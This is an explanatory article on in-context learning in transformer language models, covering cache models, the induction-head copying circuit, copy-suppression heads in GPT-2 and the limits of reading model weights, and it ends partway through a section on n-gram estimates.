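# In-context learning in language models: copying and induction from the prompt

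## Predicting from the prompt and predicting from stored statistics

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights, to improve its estimates. They normally leave the weights fixed after training. The model still predicts a passage better as it processes more of it, and it can often perform a task after a few worked examples in its input, the prompt. Researchers call this improvement from earlier text in the prompt, without any change of weights, in-context learning (ICL). They have most often attributed it to a form of copying, in which a pair of components called the induction circuit finds an earlier match for the current text and repeats what followed.

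### How a model arrives at a prediction

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the standard arithmetic. The probability of a whole sequence of tokens breaks into a product of next-token probabilities. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$, the product is

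$$P(a,b,c)=P(a)\times P(b\mid a)\times P(c\mid a,b)$$

and each further token adds one more factor.

To score or write text of any length, a language model only needs to predict each token from all the tokens before it. The usual measure of how well it does this is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, in units called nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Lower is better, and training reduces the average loss.

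Most language models today are transformers, and one run of a transformer from input to prediction is called a forward pass. The transformer first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer normally consists of a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP.

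An attention head moves information between positions. At the current position $i$ it multiplies the residual stream $x_i$ by one weight matrix to get a query. At each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it multiplies $x_j$ by a second matrix to get a key. Where query and key match well (a large dot product), the head puts a large attention weight, and the weights sum to one. A third matrix produces a value at each position; the head averages the values by attention weight, passes the result through an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at $i$:

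$$a_{i,j}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{i,j}\,x_jW_VW_O$$

Here $d_h$ is the size of the head's query and key vectors, and softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head attends to, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it copies from them. The MLP then processes each position separately, so attention is the only way for an earlier token to affect a later prediction.

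At the end of the forward pass, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, or raw score, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 2, the first token is about 7.4 times as probable. Because every component adds to the residual stream, its direct contribution to a logit is a separate term in a sum, so researchers can measure how much one head directly raised a token's logit.

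A forward pass does not change a model's weights. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. In their account, a model has its immediate context and whatever training stored in its MLPs, and nothing passes from the context into the MLPs. They use the analogy to argue for a different architecture, but the description holds for ordinary transformers whether or not one accepts their proposal.

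### One familiar name and one invented name

When the prompt is only the word "New", a trained model gives "York" a high probability as the next word, because the pair was common in its training data. Such regularities, fixed in the weights, are stored statistics, and acquiring them is called in-weights learning.

Suppose a passage introduces a Dr Branquill, an invented surname that the model splits into two tokens, "Bran" and "quill". Some sentences later, the passage reaches "Dr Bran". This pair of tokens never appears in the training data, so a table of stored pair frequencies would give "quill" a probability of zero and favour endings such as "don". A capable model still completes the surname correctly after one exposure, using information that can only have come from the prompt.

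The model uses its frozen weights to make both predictions. For "York", the weights store an association between two particular tokens. For "quill", they store a procedure that the model applies to tokens from the prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the rule that completes A B … A with B works regardless of what A and B are, which no fixed table of frequencies can do. They add that the early part of the text must be representative of the later part. If the passage later introduces a Dr Brandon, the copying rule predicts the wrong ending for the name.

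Ordinary predictions draw on both the prompt and stored statistics. In an article about New Orleans, "York" is a poor guess after "New", even though "New York" is common elsewhere.

### Cache language models

Engineers combined the two kinds of prediction by hand long before transformers. In *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition*, Kuhn and de Mori (1990) joined a conventional model, with frequencies fixed in advance, to a "cache" of recently used words. Kuhn's 1988 master's thesis of the same title shows his motive. Parameter values in the models of the day did not change after training, so the system could not adapt to a speaker.

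Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, give a striking figure for why this should help. The word "tiger" makes up 0.0037% of the words in Wikipedia and 2.8% of the words in the article on tigers. In its simplest form the mixture is

$$p(w)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{stored}}(w)+\lambda\,p_{\text{cache}}(w)$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of trust given to recent text. Let $\lambda$ be 0.2 and let the cache hold the last 200 words, among them "Branquill" once (these models treat a name as one word). The stored probability of the name is 0 and its cache probability is 1/200, or 0.005. The mixture gives it 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, a loss of 6.9 nats where the stored model alone would have an infinite loss. The gain has a price elsewhere. If "York" has a stored probability of 0.4 after "New" and does not occur in the cache, its probability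 drops to 0.32, which costs 0.22 nats.

In the thesis, the cache reduced Kuhn's perplexity from 332 to 107. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the average probability per word, and its logarithm is the loss, which fell from about 5.8 to 4.7 nats. Some of that improvement reflects a weak starting point, since the conventional component predicted a word's part of speech from the previous two and then used only how common each word was within that class. The weight given to the cache also matters. In preliminary trials in Kuhn's conference paper *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, a weight of 0.2 multiplied the probability of common nouns by 2.3 on average, while a weight of 0.9 made it lower than with no cache.

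A cache of bare word counts has an obvious defect. It raises "Branquill" by the same amount after "Dr" as after "because". Grave and colleagues repaired this by storing pairs: a vector $h_i$ summarising the text up to position $i$, and the word $x_{i+1}$ that came next. To predict, their model compares the current summary $h_t$ with every stored one and favours the words that followed similar moments:

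$$s_i=\theta\,(h_t\cdot h_i),\qquad p_{\text{cache}}(w)=\frac{\sum_{i<t,\;x_{i+1}=w}e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j<t}e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the similarity score of an earlier position. The upper sum covers only the positions followed by $w$, and the lower sum covers all of them. $\theta$ controls how strongly the scores affect the result, and at $\theta=0$ the formula reduces to plain counting. Suppose the position before the first "Branquill" has a similarity score of 8 and the other 199 entries score 0. The name then gets $e^8/(e^8+199)$, about 94% of the cache probability, and with $\lambda$ still at 0.2 its loss falls from 6.9 nats to about 1.7. This is already the basic form of match-and-copy, with stored summaries as keys and the next word as what is retrieved, but engineers wrote this lookup by hand, whereas a transformer has to learn one in training.

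In their experiments, the cache helped less when the underlying model had better stored statistics. Adding a cache of 2,000 words lowered perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles by about 30% (99.3 to 68.9) for a model trained on 2 million tokens, and by about 16% (48.7 to 40.8) on the same articles for a model trained on 103 million.

The other result comes from LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. In the development set, the target word appears earlier in more than 83% of passages, and the cache cut perplexity from 4,088 to 138. In a control set, the target word appears earlier in only 14% of passages, and the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129. No single cache weight $\lambda$ suited both sets, and Grave and colleagues suggested letting it vary with the text. In a transformer, which has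 no $\lambda$, attention heads and MLPs add to the same logits, and the balance between the prompt and stored statistics can shift from one token to the next.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the term "in-context learning" its most common use. The paper tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, by placing worked examples of a task in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. Accuracy in this setting is called few-shot accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model had to answer without a reference text, accuracy was 64.3% with an instruction and no examples, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The paper deliberately left open whether a model in this setting learns a new task or recognises one from training.

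The other meaning concerns ordinary text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured loss at each position in passages of 1,024 tokens and found that it fell roughly as a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. They could not tell whether this came from the statistics of language or from the models. The type of data clearly matters, since *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports a similar curve for video frames but not for images, where loss is highest at the first pixels and near the centre. For text, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) hypothesises that the uncertainty remaining about the next token, given the previous $n$, declines as a power of $n$ towards a floor. If so, the curve depends both on how much information the earlier text contains about the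 next token and on how much of that information the model can use.

Olsson and colleagues reduced the curve to one number by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, positions they call somewhat arbitrary. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reversed the sign so that higher is better and renamed it the token-loss difference. If the average loss is 3.2 nats at token 50 and 2.7 at token 500, the difference is 0.5, which means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.65 times as much probability at the later position.

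Olsson and colleagues expected the two measures to correlate on average, and perhaps they do, but there are good reasons to think one might change without the other. The token-loss difference averages over ordinary documents, where much of the benefit of context comes from recurring names, set phrases and a consistent topic, and where lists of worked examples are rare. A model could lose some of its ability to repeat surnames, which would shrink its token-loss difference, yet still translate a word after ten demonstrations.

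The two measures can also disagree because of how they are calculated. Accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks the right answer first. If that answer's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.45 while a rival stays at 0.50, loss drops by 0.4 nats and accuracy does not change. The token-loss difference is the gap between the losses at an early and a late position, so equal improvement at both leaves it unchanged. Early-token loss can also change for reasons that have little to do with long context. Kaplan and colleagues found that modestly sized models trained on 8-token passages beat their largest 1,024-token models on the very first tokens. Yin and Steinhardt have since shown experimentally that disabling different heads affects the two measures differently. A claim that some component "drives in-context learning" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

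### Answers inside the prompt and answers outside it

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) follows earlier work in dividing few-shot tasks into extractive tasks, whose answer appears in the prompt, and abstractive tasks, whose answer does not. Its extractive example is "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the right continuation is "pen", the first item in the list. Its abstractive example pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then gives Egypt. The model cannot copy the answer, "Cairo", because it does not appear in the prompt.

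The capital-city case needs both sources, because the examples identify the relation and the weights supply the fact. TriviaQA is similar, and GPT-3's seven-point gain there cannot have come mainly from copying answers out of the examples.

An extractive task is not necessarily easy for a copying mechanism either. In the list example, the most literal rule would find the previous colon and wrongly predict "foil" again, because "foil" followed that colon. The answer is in the prompt, but the model has to work out which item to copy. Success on extractive tasks is therefore weak evidence for literal match-and-copy, and success on abstractive tasks is evidence that another mechanism is also involved.

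### What different kinds of evidence can show

When a model completes "Branquill", we know that it used the prompt but not how. To find out how, researchers can read the weights of a small model and trace the computation from one matrix to the next. This method comes closest to a full explanation, but it becomes much harder once a model has many layers and MLPs. Mathematical proofs can show what a given architecture could or could not compute, but not which of the possible solutions training will find.

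Training studies compare saved snapshots of a model to see whether a component and an ability appear together. Many things change at once early in training, so this timing is at best suggestive evidence of a link. A stronger test changes the architecture or the data and checks whether the component and the ability both shift. Artificial tasks let the experimenter control how often a pattern recurs, and therefore whether memorising or using the prompt works better, but results from a toy vocabulary may not carry over to natural language.

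Ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component of a trained model, gives causal evidence about what depends on that component. It can still mislead when one head performs two functions, and Yin and Steinhardt argue that such overlap distorted earlier results. Researchers can also alter prompts, for instance with false facts or swapped labels, so that the prompt conflicts with stored statistics. The output then shows which source prevails, but not how. Tests on large models in everyday use are the most relevant in practice, but they usually provide the least evidence about mechanism.

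Confidence in circuit-level explanations of in-context learning tends to fall as models grow. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads, the copying half of a two-part circuit, account for most in-context learning. They rated their evidence for this "strong, causal" in small attention-only models and "medium, correlational" in large ones.

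## How the copying circuit works, read from model weights

Researchers first traced the copying circuit in models small enough to read in full. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. These models predict text far less well than full-sized ones, but they are easier to analyze. Nearly every step between the input tokens and the logits is matrix multiplication, so a researcher can multiply the weight matrices together and inspect the product. The main exception is the softmax that sets the attention weights, and much of the method consists of isolating it.

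### Where a head looks and what it writes

The four weight matrices of an attention head only ever act in pairs, so Elhage and colleagues work with two products:

$$W_{QK}=W_QW_K^{\top},\qquad W_{OV}=W_VW_O$$

The score between the current position $i$ and a position $j$ is $x_iW_{QK}x_j^{\top}/\sqrt{d_h}$, and attending to position $j$ adds $a_{i,j}\,x_jW_{OV}$ to the residual stream at $i$. The query-key part determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value part determines what it adds to the residual stream.

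Where an attention head attends is separable from what information it moves. If two positions attend equally to the same earlier token, they receive the same information from it, regardless of what they contain. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining running the model twice, first to record every attention weight and then with those weights held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

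In a one-layer model, both parts reduce to tables of tokens. Let $W_E$ hold the initial vector of each token, one per row, and let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix. The tables are

$$\underbrace{W_EW_{QK}W_E^{\top}}_{\text{where to look}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{W_EW_{OV}W_U}_{\text{what to write}}$$

and each has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. In the first, row "in" and column "keep" give the strength with which the head attends to an earlier "keep" when the current token is "in". In the second, row "keep" and column "mind" give the amount by which attending to "keep" raises the logit of "mind". Together the two entries encode the pattern "keep … in mind", which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram because other words can stand in the gap.

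Splitting the pattern between two tables can cause errors. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", since what it writes depends on "keep" alone. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

They also found that most of the heads copied, meaning that they tended to raise the logit of whatever token they attended to. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads did this. This copying is crude because a one-layer head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next according to stored statistics. In the passage about Dr Branquill, nothing in those statistics would lead the head to attend to "quill" when it reaches the second "Bran", because the pair never occurred in training. The head would need to use the fact that "quill" came straight after "Bran" earlier in this text, but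 in a one-layer model the residual stream at "quill" does not yet contain that information when the head computes its keys. Later proofs make this limit of a single layer precise.

### A head that reads what another head wrote

With a second layer the obstacle disappears, because second-layer heads read a residual stream that first-layer heads have already changed. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. In K-composition, the later head builds its keys from the earlier head's output, and in Q-composition it builds its queries from that output. Either one changes where the later head looks. In V-composition, the later head passes on what the earlier one moved. To measure K-composition, they compare the size of the combined matrix with the sizes of its factors:

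$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}(W_{OV}^{(1)})^{\top}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}$$

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the superscripts give the layer. A high value means the second-layer head's keys are sensitive to the directions in which the first-layer head writes.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that the important composition in the two-layer model it analysed most closely was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. The paper named the second-layer heads induction heads. Its original diagram, which contained a software error, showed no other significant composition. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

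The circuit begins with the previous-token head, which must find the position just before the current one. The models in the study add a sinusoidal position signal to the inputs of the queries and keys. In its simplest form, the signal at position $p$ is $(\cos\omega p,\ \sin\omega p)$, where $\omega$ sets the wavelength. Moving one position rotates the signal by a fixed angle, and a weight matrix can apply the same rotation. If $W_{QK}$ rotates the query back by one step, the score between query position $i$ and key position $j$ is proportional to $\cos(\omega(i-1-j))$, which is largest at $j=i-1$. Using several wavelengths prevents distant positions from scoring as high as $i-1$.

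The previous-token head then copies the identity of the preceding token into the current position. The residual stream at "quill" now contains both "quill" and the information that "Bran" came before it. The two stay separate because the head writes into different directions of the stream. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, which found the same circuit in its own two-layer models, described this in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In Redwood's models, the previous-token head's output-value matrix moves token identities into a new subspace, and the induction head's query-key matrix translates them back.

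Let $e(t)$ be the initial vector of token $t$. Leaving out the other heads, the residual stream at position $j$ after the first layer is approximately

$$x_j\approx e(t_j)+e(t_{j-1})\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$$

and the part of the induction head's score that matters for copying is

$$s_{i,j}\approx\frac{e(t_i)\;W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\,(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}})^{\top}\;e(t_{j-1})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

This score depends on the current token $t_i$ and on the predecessor $t_{j-1}$ of the candidate position, but not on the candidate token $t_j$ itself. When the current token is the second "Bran", the score is highest at the position of "quill", whose recorded predecessor is "Bran".

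The identity of "quill" matters only after this, when the induction head's output-value part adds $e(t_j)W_{OV}^{\text{ind}}$, weighted by attention, to the current position. The unembedding matrix turns the added vector into a higher logit for "quill". The same matrices would complete any other repeated pair.

A researcher who looked only at direct contributions to the logits would credit the induction head and miss the previous-token head, which did its decisive step many positions earlier. Elhage and colleagues use this as a general warning about attention maps. An induction head's attention pattern explains a great deal about its prediction, but the previous-token head's pattern, viewed alone, seems unrelated to copying.

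### The sequence A B C A

For example, suppose the text so far is A B C A and the model has to predict the next token. Suppose also that the induction head gives a score of 5 to a match and 0 to every other position.

| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Score for the query "A" | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
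| 4 | A (current) | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention on B is $e^5/(e^5+3)=148.4/151.4$, or about 0.98. Now suppose that the head has a copying strength of 10, meaning that full attention to a token would add 10 to its logit. The logit of B rises by 9.80. The logit of A rises by 0.13, from the stray attention at positions 1 and 4, and that of C by 0.07. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens whose logits all start at 0,

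$$P(B)=\frac{e^{9.80}}{e^{9.80}+e^{0.13}+e^{0.07}+997}\approx\frac{18{,}070}{19{,}070}\approx 0.95$$

The loss on B is about 0.05 nats. Without the head, every token would have a probability of 0.001 and the loss would be 6.9 nats.

Lowering the match score from 5 to 2 reduces attention on B to 71% and B's probability to 55%. Longer texts also weaken copying, because every additional position takes a small share of the attention. In a text of 500 tokens with a single match, a score of 5 gives the matching position only 23% of the attention, and the probability of the copied token falls to about 1%. To restore 98% attention, the head needs a score of about 10.1. A head must therefore separate matches from non-matches much more sharply to copy reliably over long texts than in the four-token case.

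Unlike trained heads, the toy head also raises logits when there is no match to copy from. For the sequence A B C D, it spreads its attention evenly and raises the logits of all four tokens by 2.5. In such cases, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special token at the start of the text. The value vector at this kind of position is small, so the head's output is close to zero.

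### Testing the weights for copying and matching

If this account is right, an induction head's weights must have two properties. The output-value table must raise the logit of the token the head attends to. The query-key table, once it includes the previous-token head, must give higher attention scores to positions whose preceding token matches the current token. Both properties amount to mapping a token to itself. They are hard to check by eye because, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

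Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues as a summary. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ merely rescales, $vM=\lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. In the output-value table, an eigenvector is a weighted group of tokens, for instance plural words or the different spellings of one word with and without a capital letter. A positive eigenvalue means roughly that the members of the group raise one another's logits. Random matrices have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a strong lean towards positive values is unlikely to arise by chance. Olsson and colleagues express the lean as a single number between −1 and 1:

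$$\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k}{\sum_k\lvert\lambda_k\rvert}$$

Computing the eigenvalues takes less computation than you might expect from the size of the tables. A typical head in these models works with vectors of only 64 numbers, and the non-zero eigenvalues of the full table equal those of the 64-by-64 matrix $W_OW_UW_EW_V$.

When Elhage and colleagues plotted each head by the eigenvalues of its two tables, every induction head was in the extreme corner where both sets are overwhelmingly positive. They considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. They argue convincingly that it isn't, because strong composition only shows that one head reads another's output. It gives no reason to expect the combined matrix to match like with like, or the output-value part to copy.

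Positive eigenvalues are still not a proof of copying. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the output-value table

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

A matrix can have eigenvalues of 1 and 2, both positive, even though attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions and say that a matrix with positive eigenvalues copies "on average". They also looked at the diagonal entries directly, and those tended to be positive too.

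### Repeated random tokens

Eigenvalue analysis becomes much more complicated in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. Their test uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, which they repeat four times after a start token. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that the head puts on tokens that directly followed earlier copies of the current token. With the start token at position 0,

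$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{75}\sum_{i=26}^{100}\ \sum_{\substack{m\ge 1\\ i-25m\ge 1}}a_{i,\;i-25m+1}$$

and they average the result over ten such sequences. At position 30, for example, the earlier copy is at position 5 and the correct target is position 6. At position 80 there are three earlier copies, and attention to position 6, 31 or 56 counts. A perfect head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.03.

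The paper's appendix describes the score differently, as an average of attention entries on tokens that "preceded" the earlier copies. Read literally, that contradicts the paper's account of the mechanism. An average over individual entries also could not exceed 0.5, but the paper reports scores as high as 0.94. The sum over the tokens that followed those copies fits both the mechanism and the reported scores.

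When a model completes "New York" for the second time in an article, the prediction could come from the weights or from the prompt. A repeated sequence of random tokens rules out statistics stored in the weights. If the tokens are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no token makes any other more likely, so on the first pass a model can do no better than about 1 in 50,000 on average, a loss of 10.8 nats. Any improvement on later passes must come from the earlier copy, so the first pass serves as a control. The test also rules out the crude copying of one-layer models, which depends on knowing which tokens plausibly follow which. Elhage and colleagues had already observed their induction heads attending to the correct positions in a random sequence repeated three times, and they considered this probably the hardest test available.

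An induction head must attend to the right token and also raise that token's logit. One score measures the attention, and a separate copying score measures the effect on the logit. In small attention-only models, both scores agree well with the corresponding measurements on the weights, which is the main justification for using them on models whose weights nobody can read directly.

The behavioural test is easy to run on any model. Olsson and colleagues found that most induction heads in their 24-layer and 40-layer models were in the first half of the network, and that some of these heads also matched translated or categorised text. Tom Lieberum applied the same criterion to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onward. A high score shows that a head copies from repeated text, but not that it works through a previous-token head. GPT-2 appears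 to contain a head that scores high without relying on one.

### A second route in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use a copied token position instead of the copied identity of the preceding token. In the sequence A B C A, an earlier head at position 4 attends to the previous A, at position 1, and copies its position signal to position 4. The induction head builds its query from this signal (Q-composition) and rotates it forward by one step. The query then matches the key at position 2, and the head copies B.

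The arithmetic uses the previous-token head's rotation in reverse. If the earlier copy was at position $p$, the rotated query gives position $j$ a score proportional to $\cos(\omega(p+1-j))$, which peaks at $j=p+1$. The two circuits move different information between positions. In the K-composition circuit, each token receives the identity of its predecessor in advance, whether or not it is needed later. In the GPT-2 version, the circuit first finds the current token's earlier copy and then computes the position after it.

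This route requires a position signal in the residual stream, because a head can copy only what the stream contains. GPT-2 adds one at the start. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied add it only to the inputs of queries and keys, so their heads can use position to decide where to attend but cannot pass it on. Rotary encoding, a popular way of representing position, has the same restriction. The online walkthrough *Induction heads* says that the Q-composition version seems to form less readily even where the architecture permits it. Its author adds that a model could in principle work out and use positions itself, but knew of no evidence that any model does.

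The evidence for the GPT-2 variant is weaker than the weight analysis of the two-layer models, because Olsson and colleagues describe the variant in a single paragraph without measurements. Their weight-based measure of prefix matching includes only K-composition with previous-token heads, so a head that used the GPT-2 variant could score highly on repeated random tokens but close to zero on that measure.

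### Heads that suppress copying

GPT-2 also contains heads that work against copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analysed one of them, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7 of GPT-2 Small), in *Copy Suppression*. In their example, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more probable. If "love" had a logit of 6 and "war" a logit of 5, "love" would be 2.7 times as probable as "war". Lowering the logit of "love" by 2 would instead make "war" 2.7 times as probable as "love".

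An induction head's query represents the current token, but L10H7's query represents the token the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues tested this by using each token's unembedding vector as the query and comparing it with keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, this could have meant only that the head matches identical tokens, but the match was much weaker when they used an ordinary input token in the query instead of the predicted one. In their test of the head's output-value circuit, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most in 84.70% of cases.

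They then asked how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary web text this mechanism accounts for. They built a stripped-down head that could look only at the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the logits of those tokens. As a baseline they replaced the head's direct effect with its average. With $\bar D$ as the mean difference from the intact model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, the share explained is

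$$1-\frac{\bar D_{\text{stripped-down}}}{\bar D_{\text{averaged}}}=76.9\%$$

In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, the figure was 88.1%. This is an unusually thorough explanation for a component of a model trained on natural text. It does not cover when the head acts or how strongly, because the stripped-down version takes both from the original head.

On repeated random tokens, head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small attends to the same position as an induction head but lowers the logit of the token there. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads of this type in large models. L10H7 had the strongest such effect of any head in its model, and it also ranked first for suppressing copied names in an unrelated task. McDougall and colleagues conclude that one general behaviour explains both results. The probability of a copied token can therefore reflect two opposing contributions. A head can also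 have the same attention pattern as an induction head without being one, and only the copying score distinguishes the two.

Nobody has established why training produces such heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they may correct naive copying by earlier layers, or reduce overconfidence in general. Removing the direct effect of L10H7 changes GPT-2 Small from overconfident to underconfident, but the researchers caution that this could be a side effect. Another suggestion is that the heads counteract the shared embedding matrix, which would tend to make a model repeat the current token. That cannot be the whole explanation, since weaker versions of these heads appear in models without a shared matrix.

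Copy suppression also complicates experiments that disable copying heads, because once the copied prediction disappears, there is nothing left to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured this with sentences such as one in which John and Mary visit a shop and Mary then hands some milk to someone. The right completion is "John", and three heads copy that name from earlier in the sentence. When they disabled these heads, later heads made up part of the loss, and two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of that compensation. The drop in performance can therefore understate how much the disabled heads contributed.

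### How far weight reading has got

The main obstacle is the MLP, which applies a nonlinear function to its inputs, so researchers cannot multiply the matrices on either side of it into one table. MLPs contain about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. Many attention heads also take MLP outputs as input, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that their method covers less than a third of such a model. Olsson and colleagues stated in 2022 that they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs. In larger models, researchers infer the K-composition circuit from heads that behave the same way as those in smaller models.

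Even attention-only models are understood only in a limited sense. Elhage and colleagues compare this to understanding a giant linear regression, where the procedure is clear but there are far too many numbers to keep in mind. They also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes it harder to compare the contributions of different paths.

The Redwood replication tested how complete the simple description is. Scherlis and his colleagues replaced a head's real attention with an idealised rule and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, a rule of always attending to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a rule of attending to exact matches, or otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%. In the surname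 example, matching two tokens would mean finding "Dr Bran" and not just "Bran", which helps if the text also mentions bran as a cereal. The remaining quarter or so of the induction head's contribution depended on attention that neither rule describes, even though the model had only two layers.

Singh, Moskovitz and Saxe later studied the circuit in finer detail by holding individual steps of the computation fixed during training on a task built from images of handwritten characters. According to the teaching text *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), Singh and colleagues distinguished three subcircuits: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching queries to keys, and copying the answer to the output. This division of the K-composition circuit matches the one from the weight analysis, although the study concerns how the parts develop more than how they work in a finished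 language model.

Progress on models with MLPs has been slower. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues wrote that induction heads had been explained in detail comparable to their own work only in toy models. Their analysis of L10H7 handled one MLP, the first, by treating its output as each token's "effective embedding" and using matrix products from there. They could not give the same account for larger models, though in GPT-2 Medium the test for matching predicted tokens identified two heads that were also among the strongest suppressors of copied names.

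Newer methods address the obstacle by translating a model's internal vectors into more readable parts before tracing the computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Sparse autoencoders re-express each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and by mid-2024 they could extract features from models with billions of weights. Transcoders do something similar for the computation inside an MLP, which lets researchers trace a path through it. Both only approximate the original model, whereas the matrix products of 2021 were exact apart from the handling of normalisation. Barez and colleagues still see a gap between what models can do and how well anyone can explain how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow.

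## What can be proved about copying and its limits

So far the copying circuit has had a single earlier match to find. Most tokens in ordinary text have several, with different successors. An induction head gives every position that follows an earlier copy of the current token the same score, and so an equal share of the attention. If A has occurred four times, followed by B three times and by C once, three quarters of the head's attention falls on B and one quarter on C. These shares are the word-pair frequencies of the text so far:

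$$\hat P(m\mid A)=\frac{n_m}{n}$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of times token $m$ has followed A, and $n$ is the sum of these counts.

The head therefore estimates frequencies, but the model does not automatically output them. If full attention to a token adds 10 to its logit, B's logit rises by 7.5 and C's by 2.5. This makes B about 148 times as probable as C, although it was only three times as frequent. To predict the frequencies, a model has to use the attention shares directly as probabilities, or convert them to logarithms in a later component such as an MLP.

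### Strict counting and softer matching

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, used the direct reading to work out exactly which estimates an induction circuit can produce. Their texts come from Markov chains of order $k$, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. They built a two-layer transformer without MLPs. In its first layer, $k$ heads copy the preceding $k$ tokens into each position. A single head in the second layer compares those copies with the last $k$ tokens of the text and adds $\beta$ to the score for each one that agrees. Let $n_r(m)$ be the number of earlier positions that hold token $m$ and whose preceding tokens agree with the current ones in $r$ places, and let $n_r$ be the total over all tokens. In a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the model's prediction is

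$$P(m)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/V+\sum_{r=0}^{k}e^{\beta r}\,n_r(m)}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_{r=0}^{k}e^{\beta r}\,n_r}$$

where $\kappa$ is the score of a special token at the start of the text. Without such a token, the terms in $e^{\kappa}$ disappear. (The original formula allows a different $\beta$ for each of the $k$ places.)

When $\beta$ is large, exact matches outweigh everything else and the formula reduces to strict counting. Strict counting works badly on short texts, because exact matches of several tokens are rare and any continuation that has not yet occurred gets a probability of zero. A smaller $\beta$ lets partial matches contribute.

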